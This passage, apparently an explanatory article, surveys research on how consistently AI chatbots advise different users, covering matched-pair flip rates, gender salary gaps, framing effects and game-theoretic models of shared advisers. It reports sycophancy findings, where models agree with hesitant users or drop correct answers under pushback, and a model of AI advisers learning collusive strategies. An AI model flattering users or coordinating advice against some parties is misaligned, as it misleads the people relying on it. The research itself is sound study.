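# Consistency of Advice from General-Purpose AI Systems Across Users and Contexts

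## What consistent advice is and how it is tested

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. People ask them questions they might otherwise ask a doctor, lawyer, careers adviser or friend. The chatbots' advice is consistent if people who ask the same question, and whose situations are alike in the ways that matter, get the same recommendation.

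In one medical experiment, two people who described the same symptoms to the same model got different advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to play patients in written scenarios and decide what care they needed. About three quarters of them had a chatbot's help. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Both typed that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model recommended that one lie down in a dark room and correctly recommended emergency care to the other.

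One pair of conversations is not enough to show whether this is a fault of consistency. Only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would want to know that, so some difference between the replies could be legitimate. The advice to lie down was still bad, because the other symptoms were alarming enough on their own and a careful adviser would at least have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o might also have answered the first message differently on a second try, so chance may explain part of the difference.

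### Relevant and irrelevant differences

Because a chatbot's replies vary from one try to the next, its advice on a question is really a probability distribution over recommendations. Asked whether some symptom calls for a doctor, it might recommend going 80 times in 100 and waiting the other 20. Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for the relevant facts, $z$ for everything else in the text that the model receives, and $a$ for a recommendation. The advice is then $P(a \mid q, r, z)$, and it is consistent if

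$$P(a \mid q, r, z) = P(a \mid q, r, z')$$

for any two versions $z$ and $z'$ of everything else. The wording of the question belongs in $z$, and so do the user's name (usually), the small talk earlier in the conversation and any hint of the answer the user hopes for.

This condition does not limit how much the answers scatter. A chatbot that recommends seeing the doctor 80% of the time, whoever asks, satisfies it, but two users can still get opposite advice by chance. Scatter is therefore a separate defect and needs its own measurement.

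Most of the difficulty is in deciding which facts belong in $r$ and which in $z$. A relevant difference is one that a well-informed, impartial adviser would act on. Suppose two people ask a chatbot which antibiotics they might discuss with a dentist, and one of them is allergic to penicillin. The chatbot should tailor its advice, which means changing it to fit the user, because giving both people the same list would be dangerous.

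In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four models 80,000 queries asking what salary to request. They held occupation and experience constant and changed only whether the first name and pronouns were a woman's or a man's. All four models recommended higher salary targets for the men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

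Most people would call that tailoring wrong, but some would defend it. Women may on average care more about flexible work and men more about pay, in which case a name carries some information about what the user wants. Born and colleagues reject this defense. They argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate, and that the preferences themselves partly reflect the workplaces people expect to face. The defense is stronger for another of their findings, that the models ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, than for the salary target. Someone who values flexibility might trade pay for it, but nobody in these queries had said so. A negotiation coach could also argue that if employers punish women for bold demands, gender is relevant to tactics even when it doesn't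 affect what the work is worth.

No one can sort facts into relevant and irrelevant once and for all, because the same fact can matter to one question and not to another. A user's sex is relevant to some medical questions but not to whether an employer owes overtime, which can depend on the user's location. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) handles this by choosing questions for which the user's race and gender should not change the advice. Its medical prompts cover only symptoms for which the right advice does not depend on either, its salary prompts state every legitimate determinant of pay, and its legal prompts name the place whose law applies. Any difference between groups then counts as bias. Testers have to defend how they sort the facts for each question, because anyone who disagrees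 with the sorting will disagree with the result.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes a reply one fragment of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling, and repeats the calculation with that fragment added to the text. An early draw can change the rest of the reply, so the same question can lead to different recommendations. Developers can make the draw less random by lowering a setting called temperature. When it is near zero, the most likely fragment is almost always chosen. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), an audit of bias in older models, used a temperature of 0.1 for most of its tests. For salary advice, it added runs at 0.6 to get more varied figures, and repeated each query 30 times.

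The probabilities depend on the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes. The context includes the question, the earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, a stored summary of the user's past chats, called a memory profile. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, in which the relevant facts are not separated from the rest. A first name enters the same calculation as a symptom, and whether the name affects the recommendation depends on what the model learned in training.

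The context usually opens with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company puts before the user's message and the user usually does not see. It can be one line telling the model to advise on a salary negotiation, as in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, or include a lot of information about the user. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the demographic details and questionnaire answers of some of the people it was advising and withheld them for others. Two products running on the same model can give different advice because their makers wrote different instructions.

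Preference training happens before anyone uses the product. Developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly, or that another model predicts they would. A model can also grade answers against a written standard. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a procedure in which Claude writes two responses to an invented relationship problem, and a separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow Anthropic's constitution, a document on how the model should behave. If human or model graders reward agreement, training can produce sycophancy, which means favouring what the user believes, wants or has done beyond what the evidence supports.

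Any of these stages can make advice differ between users, and a test from outside rarely shows which one did. Born and colleagues say their salary gap could have come from the original training text, preference training, system prompts or sampling, and that they cannot tell which from their design.

### Matched pairs, flip rates and baseline disagreement

The standard test is adapted from older studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers sent employers near-identical applications under different names. A tester writes a matched pair of prompts, which differ in only one feature, sends both to the model and compares the recommendations. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the recommendation changes. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), for example, pooled results from 11 models in ten fields of decision-making, from lending to criminal justice, and found that changing a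 demographic detail flipped 2.2% of decisions on average.

That number means little without a baseline, because sampling alone can change a model's answer to the same prompt. The tester therefore also has to send the identical prompt twice, many times over, and count how often the two answers differ. Suppose the answers differ in 15% of pairs with identical prompts and 18% of pairs with a changed name. Only the excess, three percentage points, can be attributed to the name, so reporting the full 18% as its effect would be a sixfold overstatement.

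Even the three-point gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, it falls just short of the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance, and reaching the threshold takes roughly 1,200 independent pairs of each kind. With 100 pairs of each kind, the gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

The baseline also has to be measured on the model being tested. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a paper on assigning questions to models, compared two runs of the same questions and found that 5.37% of answers changed overall. Gemini 3.7 Flash changed none of its answers, while DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 32. A configuration change between the runs caused some of these differences, but the range is too wide for one model's baseline to be useful in testing another.

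Flip rates have a less obvious weakness, which a little algebra brings out. Take a yes-or-no question on which the model recommends "yes" with probability $p$ in one version of the prompt and $p'$ in the other. Two answers to the first version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two answers to the second with probability $2p'(1-p')$. One answer from each version disagrees with probability $p(1-p') + p'(1-p)$. Subtract the average of the two baselines from this flip rate and what remains is

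$$(p - p')^2.$$

The excess is the square of the shift in probability, so a large shift can produce a small excess. If a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor to 90% of users called Emma and 80% of users called Jack, the baselines are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, and the flip rate is 26%. The excess is only one point, although the chatbot is ten points less likely to recommend a doctor to Jack. By the same formula, an excess of three points over an average baseline of 15% would mean a shift of about 17 points on a single question. The flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the shift, so a name that always makes the recommendation less likely can have the same flip rate as one that raises and lowers its likelihood equally often.

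For these reasons, many studies compare the distributions themselves. Born and colleagues compare average salary targets, and Tonneau and colleagues compare the rate of "yes" answers with and without a demographic cue. Both approaches still need repeated answers and a recommendation that a program can extract. Tonneau and colleagues get one by requiring only a "yes", "no" or dollar figure. This makes 14.8 million prompts manageable but ignores tone, caveats and explanation, which a real user would also take in.

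Changing exactly one feature is difficult. A first name can suggest race, age and social class as well as gender, which is why Born and colleagues used several names for each gender. Rewriting a question in another dialect also changes its grammar and reading level, so the advice may flip for reasons unrelated to the group that the dialect was meant to signal. Researchers also usually test the model through a programming interface, without the system prompt and filters that the consumer product adds. Tonneau and colleagues warn that their results for GPT-5.2 may not match what ChatGPT users see.

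### Consistency and accuracy

Advice is consistent if similar cases get similar advice, but it can still be wrong for all of them. A chatbot that told everyone with a violent headache to lie down would pass every matched-pair test. In the salary case, a developer could close the gap by raising the women's figure or lowering the men's, and either change would make the advice consistent. Which figure serves the user better depends on the labour market.

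An accuracy score can also be mistaken for a measure of consistency. When Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full text of their ten scenarios, 60 times each, it chose the right level of care in 64.7% of answers. A model could get about that average by always being right on six or seven scenarios and always wrong on the rest, which would be perfectly consistent, or by varying its answers on all ten. Distinguishing between these cases requires a breakdown by scenario.

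A change of answer is not always a failure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven models, comparing each reply to a user's objection with a matched control from which they had deleted the objection. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A flip rate counts both the same way, so when the answer is known, testers should record whether each flip moved toward or away from it. Much personal advice has no answer key, so testers may be able to measure only its consistency, not its correctness.

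### How many people ask chatbots for advice

Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead for ChatGPT, told Kantrowitz that the chatbot has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from one billion two months earlier (*OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*, 2026). Several rival platforms report hundreds of millions of users, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). These are the companies' own counts.

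How many of those people want advice depends on what counts as advice. Anthropic counted only conversations in which people ask what they should do in their personal lives, and found that these made up about 6% of a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The United Nations University (UNU) article *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of ChatGPT messages as of June 2025 sought information or advice, a broader category that includes plain factual questions. Practical guidance was the most common topic, at 29%, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) still lists it among the leading uses.

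Luettgau and colleagues counted people instead of messages. Drawing on consumer surveys and usage data, they estimate that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. This is compatible with Anthropic's 6%, since someone who asks for advice every week may use the chatbot for other things every day. If 20% of ChatGPT's present users regularly asked for personal advice, that would be some 240 million people. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (OPB, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, though many of them are presumably looking something up and have no decision to make.

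## When different advice leads to actions that clash

When a chatbot gives two people different advice, it usually harms only the person who got the worse answer. The patient whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room was in danger regardless of what it told the other patient. But different advice can also lead people to take incompatible actions, which either can't all be carried out or defeat one another if they are. Two sisters who separately ask where their father should live, and put deposits on different care homes, have this problem even if both homes are good.

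For different advice to set whole groups at odds, five things have to be true:

1. The chatbot's advice on the question differs between users.
2. The difference follows group lines, such as age, politics or side of a dispute.
3. People act on the advice.
4. Their actions affect one another.
5. Nothing corrects the mismatch in time.

If any link fails, the groups don't clash, though individuals may still suffer. Born and colleagues collected salary advice that differed by gender, but one applicant's request rarely interferes with another's. Later sections cover the evidence for and against these links.

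### Random scatter and group differences

Suppose a charity pairs 1,000 teenagers with 1,000 pensioners for weekly video calls. The two partners in each pair have to use the same app, either X or Y. The apps are equally good, and the partners can't contact each other before the first call. All 2,000 people ask a chatbot which app to install and do what it recommends. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person's best choice is whichever app their partner chooses.

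Say the chatbot recommends X to most people and Y to a random 10% of each group. Most teenagers and most pensioners then install X. A pair fails to connect if one partner has X and the other Y, which happens with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

Now suppose the chatbot picks up age from the way people write, and recommends X to 90% of the teenagers and Y to 90% of the pensioners. The probability becomes

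$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

About 820 pairs miss their first call, compared with 180 before.

In both cases, two teenagers picked at random disagree 18% of the time, and so do two pensioners. A tester who sampled only one group therefore could not see how much worse the second case is. The extra 64 percentage points come from the gap between the groups and equal the square of that gap ($0.8^2 = 0.64$), as in the formula for flip rates.

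The extra mismatch depends on the square of the gap between the groups, so it shrinks quickly when people ignore the advice. If half of each group follow the advice and the rest toss a coin, the gap halves and the extra mismatch falls to a quarter, or 16 points. Tossing coins is still a poor way to coordinate. It lowers the mismatch from 82% to 58% when advice is split by age, but raises it from 18% to 42% when only a random 10% get a different answer.

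Pairs that miss their first call will presumably try something else. If each partner switches apps with probability one half, half of the mismatched pairs connect at each new attempt, and the share of pairs still unconnected falls from 82% to about 5% after four attempts. If both partners always switch, they keep missing each other. If both go back to the chatbot, it may well repeat the same advice. Some decisions, such as a vote or an evacuation, leave no time for a second attempt.

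Users could also tell the chatbot that they need to match someone else's choice. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on game theory, the heads of IT at two hospitals choose between the same two options without talking to each other. In its written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a coordination game and looked for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to pick it. Most of the models tested did the same.

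In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by asking 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. When they had no reason to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time and two people 14%. When the instructions rewarded matching, the figures rose to 72% and 31%. Two different models matched 53% of the time. Choosing between two apps should be easier than picking one city out of thousands, but every copy in this experiment received identical wording, and a teenager and a pensioner would word their questions differently.

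### Compatible advice need not be identical

In some situations, people need to do different things. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can wait or go. The table gives their payoffs, driver A's first. Game theorists call this game Chicken.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Giving both drivers the same advice works badly here. If a chatbot tells both to go and they do, they crash. If it tells both to wait and they do, each gets 6, which gives the highest combined payoff. But a driver who expects the other to wait can get 7 by going.

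Without advice, the drivers might settle into a mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses at random, with probabilities such that neither gains by changing strategy. Each driver waits with probability 2/3. Going then earns $7 \times 2/3 = 4.67$ on average, and waiting earns $6 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/3 = 4.67$. Both drivers go, and crash, one time in nine.

In 1974, the mathematician Robert Aumann described a way to do better, called a correlated equilibrium. An adviser draws one of three equally likely cards: both wait, only A goes, or only B goes. The adviser then tells each driver only their own instruction. Each driver gets $(6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5$ on average, and they never crash.

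This only works if both drivers want to obey. A driver told to go can infer that the other was told to wait, so going earns 7 and waiting would earn 6. For a driver told to wait, the other is equally likely to be waiting or going, so waiting earns $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$ on average and going would earn $(7 + 0)/2 = 3.5$. Each driver therefore gains by obeying, provided the other obeys too. The instructions must be private, because a driver who saw the "both wait" card would go.

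The drivers get opposite instructions two times in three, yet the advice is consistent in the sense defined earlier, because the adviser tells each driver to wait with probability 2/3, whoever the driver is. The drivers benefit because the adviser draws one card for both. If a chatbot answered them in separate conversations and drew each answer independently with the same odds, they would be back in the mixed equilibrium, with an average payoff of 4.67 each and a crash one time in nine.

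A group difference could do the work of the card. Suppose the chatbot always told younger drivers to go and older ones to wait. A younger and an older driver would never crash, but the younger would get 7 every time and the older 2. Advice can therefore differ along group lines, fit together perfectly and still be unfair, and there would be no crash to draw anyone's attention to it. (Two younger drivers who met on the bridge would both go.)

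### When identical advice causes the jam

In another example, the 2,000 teenagers and pensioners each drive a car to the same stadium and can choose between two roads. Each road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If a chatbot tells everyone that road X is clear, and everyone believes it, they all spend 30 minutes on X while Y is empty. The table compares four patterns of advice for the video calls and for the roads, assuming that everyone follows the advice.

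| Advice | Pairs with different apps | Average drive |
|---|---|---|
| X to everyone | 0% | 30 minutes |
| X to 90% of each group | 18% | 26.4 minutes |
| X or Y at random, with equal odds | 50% | 20 minutes |
| X to 90% of one group, Y to 90% of the other | 82% | 20 minutes |

The advice that ruins most of the calls also gives the shortest average drive. Random variation, a defect in medical advice, reduces congestion just as well and treats everyone alike. Whether a difference in advice is harmful therefore depends on how people's actions interact, which a flip rate alone does not measure.

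Ballestero and colleagues prove that if two users send the same message to the same algorithm, and it involves no randomness, they get the best possible result when they need to match and the worst possible when they need to differ. Their experiment suggests that real models also tend to match. When the instructions rewarded different answers, two copies of a model still gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people and 9% for two different models. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. Raising the temperature or having models reason in writing before answering reduced matching, but people were still better at giving different answers. The data are from November 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

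A navigation service can avoid a traffic jam by sending drivers on different routes. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested this with 33 undergraduates, who each made 100 choices among three routes. The students took part one at a time, and the researchers simulated the other traffic from earlier participants' choices. The private recommendations would cut total travel time by about 13% if everyone followed them. The students followed about 87% of them.

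That rate probably overstates how well the scheme works, because the researchers had told the students to follow recommendations more often when earlier participants had rated them highly, and paid them more for choosing as earlier participants had. Zhu and Savla also report that in older experiments with games such as Chicken, people were more likely to obey if they understood how the adviser chose its recommendations, if the scheme left both sides better off, and if they trusted the other person to obey. Someone who asks a chatbot for directions usually knows none of these things.

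### One adviser with clients on several sides

A popular chatbot has users on both sides of many encounters, such as those between tenants and landlords. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if each AI adviser chose its advice to maximise its own clients' total payoff. Clients in the model always follow the advice. They don't know which adviser the other party uses, but everyone knows each adviser's share of the clients.

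Shaki and colleagues prove that, in a single encounter, shared advice makes new outcomes possible only if some adviser has clients in more than one role. If one chatbot advised only tenants and another only landlords, the equilibria would be the same as if people decided for themselves.

Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what can change when the roles overlap. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Each person scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so without shared advice both defect.

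If one adviser has 90% of the clients in each role and a rival has the other 10%, the large adviser's clients mostly meet one another, so it does best by telling them to cooperate. The small adviser's clients mostly meet these cooperators, so it tells them to defect. The large adviser's clients average −2.3 and the small adviser's −0.4. People get opposite advice depending on which product they use, and the small adviser's clients exploit the large adviser's, but both groups do better than the −4 they would have got without the advice.

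An adviser's size can also benefit its clients. In a coordination game where only the majority gets paid, the large adviser's clients earn more, because the small adviser's clients are usually in the minority when the two advisers recommend different options.

If encounters repeat, the advisers can sustain many more outcomes by punishing any adviser that breaks the pattern. In one example, investigators question a planner, a burglar and a driver after a heist, and each suspect names one of the others. If two name the same person, that person pays a fine and the accusers get a smaller reward. If each is named exactly once, all three go free. The three together therefore do best when each gets different advice, with the planner told to accuse the burglar, the burglar to accuse the driver, and the driver to accuse the planner. An adviser could gain in a single encounter by changing some of its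 clients' instructions, but over many encounters the threat of punishment can sustain the arrangement, at least approximately.

The advisers cannot easily tell whom to punish, because they see what people did but not who advised them. In the proof, the advisers take turns being under review, and the one under review makes test moves at secret times. If a rival breaks the pattern at the same moment, behaviour shifts more than the adviser under review could have caused alone, which clears that adviser. If the pattern breaks too often without such a large shift, the others punish the adviser under review.

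Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future and make no claim about current products. Their assumption that clients always obey is strong, but their assumption about the advisers' aims seems further from current practice. Developers mostly train today's chatbots to give each user a useful reply, without considering the combined payoffs of all users. Shaki and colleagues respond that learning systems can develop strategies nobody programmed, as pricing algorithms did when they learned to keep prices high. That makes the scenario possible, but it doesn't show that any chatbot is heading towards it.

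### Compatible for the advised, costly for others

Rival firms can also benefit from advice that fits together, at their customers' expense. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 people, in 43 groups of three, play owners of competing firms who chose how much to produce in each of 25 periods. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the others' output, all three produce 24.75 units and earn about 613 each. If each produces only 16.5 units, the price nearly doubles and each earns about 817, although any one firm could then earn more by increasing its output.

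Some groups received no advice. For the others, a simple algorithm calculated each firm's best reply to what its rivals had produced in the previous period and added random noise. It gave each firm its own figure in some groups and all three firms the average in others. In a further set of groups, it gave each firm its own figure lowered by 8.25 units, the difference between the competitive and the collusive quantity. The participants knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but not that some of it was biased.

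By the last period, the biased advice had reduced firms' output to 6.1 units below that of firms without advice and 3.4 units below that of firms with unbiased individual advice. The fitted trend puts their output at about 21.5 units, which is below the competitive level but well above the fully collusive level. Their profits were about 265 higher than those of firms without advice. They were also 109 higher than those of firms with unbiased individual advice, but that difference was not statistically significant.

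The evidence on individual versus shared advice is weaker. Participants moved towards unbiased advice faster when it was individual, but output did not reach the competitive level significantly faster with one kind than the other. Calling advice "individual" may have just made it sound better. For budget reasons, Rebholz and colleagues left out groups with shared, biased advice, so they cannot tell whether giving each person a separate figure helps or hinders collusion. The experiment shows that people can coordinate using advice that isn't identical, but the biased figures all leaned the same way, and no group received advice designed to push its members in different directions.

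### Advisers who expect a second opinion

A human adviser may also change a recommendation because the client might consult a chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who can predict what the AI would recommend but not whether the client will consult it. In the model, the client's decision is a weighted average of the client's initial view, the adviser's figure and, if the client consults the AI, the AI's figure. To make that average correct, the adviser shifts the recommendation away from the AI's.

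Suppose a financial planner thinks a client should save $100 a week, the client's first guess is also $100, and the AI would recommend $130. The client averages their own guess with whatever advice they get. If the client never consults the AI, the planner should recommend $100. If the client always consults it, the planner should recommend $70, because the average of 100, 70 and 130 is 100. If there is a 50% chance that the client consults it, the best recommendation is about $91. The client then settles on about $95 without the AI's advice and about $107 with it. If two spouses planned a joint budget this way and only one consulted the AI, they would start about $12 apart, even though the planner had told them the same thing.

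In general, the adviser's smallest achievable loss, measured as the expected squared distance from the target, is

$$L = \frac{p(1-p)t^2}{(1-p)(1+t)^2 + p}\,(r-s)^2.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the client consults the AI, $r$ is the adviser's target and $s$ is the AI's recommendation. The ratio $t$ is the weight the client gives the AI divided by the combined weight of the adviser and the client's own view. In the savings example, $t$ is one half. The loss is zero if clients never or always consult the AI, and greatest at $p = 1 - 1/(t+2)$, which is 60% in the example. The model assumes that clients take the adviser's figure at face value. A client who realised that the planner had said $91 but meant $100 might stop trusting the planner.

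Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people played city managers for a university course assignment and made 32 forecasts each. The advice consisted of prewritten figures with labels such as "enterprise AI" for the city's own system and "personal AI" for an outside assistant. When participants saw both, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first guess, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI in their final forecasts.

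In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's figure. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character one. Twenty people never saw the figure and three always did, so an adviser who knew only the average would misjudge many clients.

The researchers also tried a crude form of counteraction, moving the enterprise AI's figure to the opposite side of the true answer from the personal AI's, at the same distance. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when they left the enterprise figure alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the policy may not have helped at all. The researchers also used the true answer to set the enterprise figure, which no real adviser could do. The personal AI's figure appeared automatically in these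 rounds, which removed the uncertainty about whether it would be consulted. In the model, that uncertainty causes the adviser's loss.

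## Differences from chance and wording

Two people can send a chatbot exactly the same message and get different recommendations because of sampling. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this, but in practice some variation remains.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a user should take a risky step, such as signing a settlement. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all at temperature zero, and they could answer only "yes", "no" or "uncertain". When the same prompt was sent three times, 7.1% of the pairs of answers disagreed.

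One known cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The probabilities for a given prompt can therefore shift very slightly with the number of requests being handled. That rarely matters, but when two fragments are almost equally likely, it can change which one is more likely, and the rest of the reply builds on the one chosen.

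A temperature of zero also distorts tests of wording. Suppose a model that replies in one word has a 52% chance of saying "yes" to one phrasing of a question and a 48% chance for another. With ordinary sampling, both phrasings get a nearly even mix of answers, so the wording hardly matters. At temperature zero, the first phrasing almost always gets "yes" and the second almost always gets "no". Most chatbot app users can't choose the temperature, so flip rates measured at zero may not match what they see.

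### How often identical prompts disagree

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals was true. They put each question ten times to each of two models, GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
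| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |

The press article *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (Petrova, 2026) mixes up two of these rows. It reports that the 2025 model gave identical answers for only 73% of the statements, but 73% is the share the model got right every time.

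GPT-5 mini gave mixed answers on the other 13.2% of hypotheses. If nine of ten answers agree, 20% of the pairs of answers differ, and if they split five to five, 56% do. Two randomly chosen runs therefore disagreed on between 3% and 7% of all hypotheses.

Even this modest figure partly reflects a tendency to call hypotheses true, since a model that called every hypothesis true would be perfectly consistent. GPT-5 mini correctly rejected only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support.

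Answers to open-ended questions vary much more. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) is a researcher's account of their own larger test, which ran each of a set of legal tasks 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings meant to make the answers as stable as possible. The table shows the range of consistency across the four models.

| Type of task | Complex version | Simpler version |
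|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

Whether a non-compete clause binds someone is a question of the second type. But answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so two replies that called the clause unenforceable for different reasons counted as a mismatch. The figures therefore overstate how often two clients would get opposite advice. On the simpler tasks, the best model, Opus 4, still gave mismatched conclusions about one time in fifteen, close to the rate that Zhang and colleagues found for identical prompts.

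### Chances of success and chances of failure

A 60% chance that an investment pays off is also a 40% chance that it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI advice depends on which figure the user gives. They prepared 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal rights, each with four different probabilities. In one scenario, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gives the chance of a good outcome, and the other the chance of not getting one.

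Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of pairs. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini and between 21.6% and 33.4% for the other six, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without GPT-4o-mini, the average would be about 27%.

Only 0.6% of pairs changed between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", and most were toward "no" when the prompt gave the chance of failure. Of 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain", which together make up 92%. People who rated a sample of the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them also found that the replies to the failure version made the action sound riskier.

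Chance explains little of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some of the scenarios in a conversational style and repeated each prompt. Answers to opposite framings disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for answers to identical prompts.

One possible defence of the models is that people who mention the chance of failure are probably worried about it, and a good adviser might respond by asking how much they can afford to lose. Changing the answer from "uncertain" to "no" is harder to justify, because the user may have copied the figure from a leaflet, and the odds are the same either way.

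### Questions that invite a yes

People often ask a chatbot to confirm a choice they have nearly made. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 such decisions. Half were matters of taste, such as a cat's name, and half were weightier, such as whether to rent or buy. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The first version, from July 2026, covered 45 models, and the October version adds recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

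The table shows how often the models answered "yes", on average, to a neutral question and to a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?".

| Wording | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models agree with users who sound unsure more often than with users who sound confident, by 21 to 30 points, and the pattern holds in nearly every model. Part of the gap may come from how the unsure wording is read. A model may take "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" as a question about whether the name has any chance of being the better one, and it could fairly say yes to that for both names. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is harder to read that way, and its gap is the smallest of the three.

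The effect of adding "right?" to a question has changed over time. Compared with the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?", it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the effects in older models were too small to be statistically significant, and they shrank when Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, so some of the early agreement was a preference for the word "yes". The drop in agreement in newer models remained after that change. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 59% of choices when asked "Should I go with...?" and 8% when asked "I should go with..., right?".

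Parikh doubts that newer models have learned to discount leading questions, since the same models readily agree with a preference that the user states without the tag.

The neutral question "Should I go with...?" got a yes 71% of the time, averaged over both options in each decision. The rates for two rival options therefore add up to 142% on average, so the models must often approve both. If one partner asks whether to rent and the other asks whether to buy, and the chatbot answers at these average rates, both will get a yes at least 42% of the time. Naming both options in the question cuts the yes rate to 31%, so the partners would then often both get a no. A full reply would probably mention the other option, but a test of one-word answers can't show this.

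### The order of the story

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 summaries of six real Polish criminal cases and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Each summary had one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, and the researchers varied which came first. In half the conditions, they also asked for a rating after the first passage. They ran 720 trials on each model and compared the results with ratings from an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

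| Average final rating | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, incriminating evidence first | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
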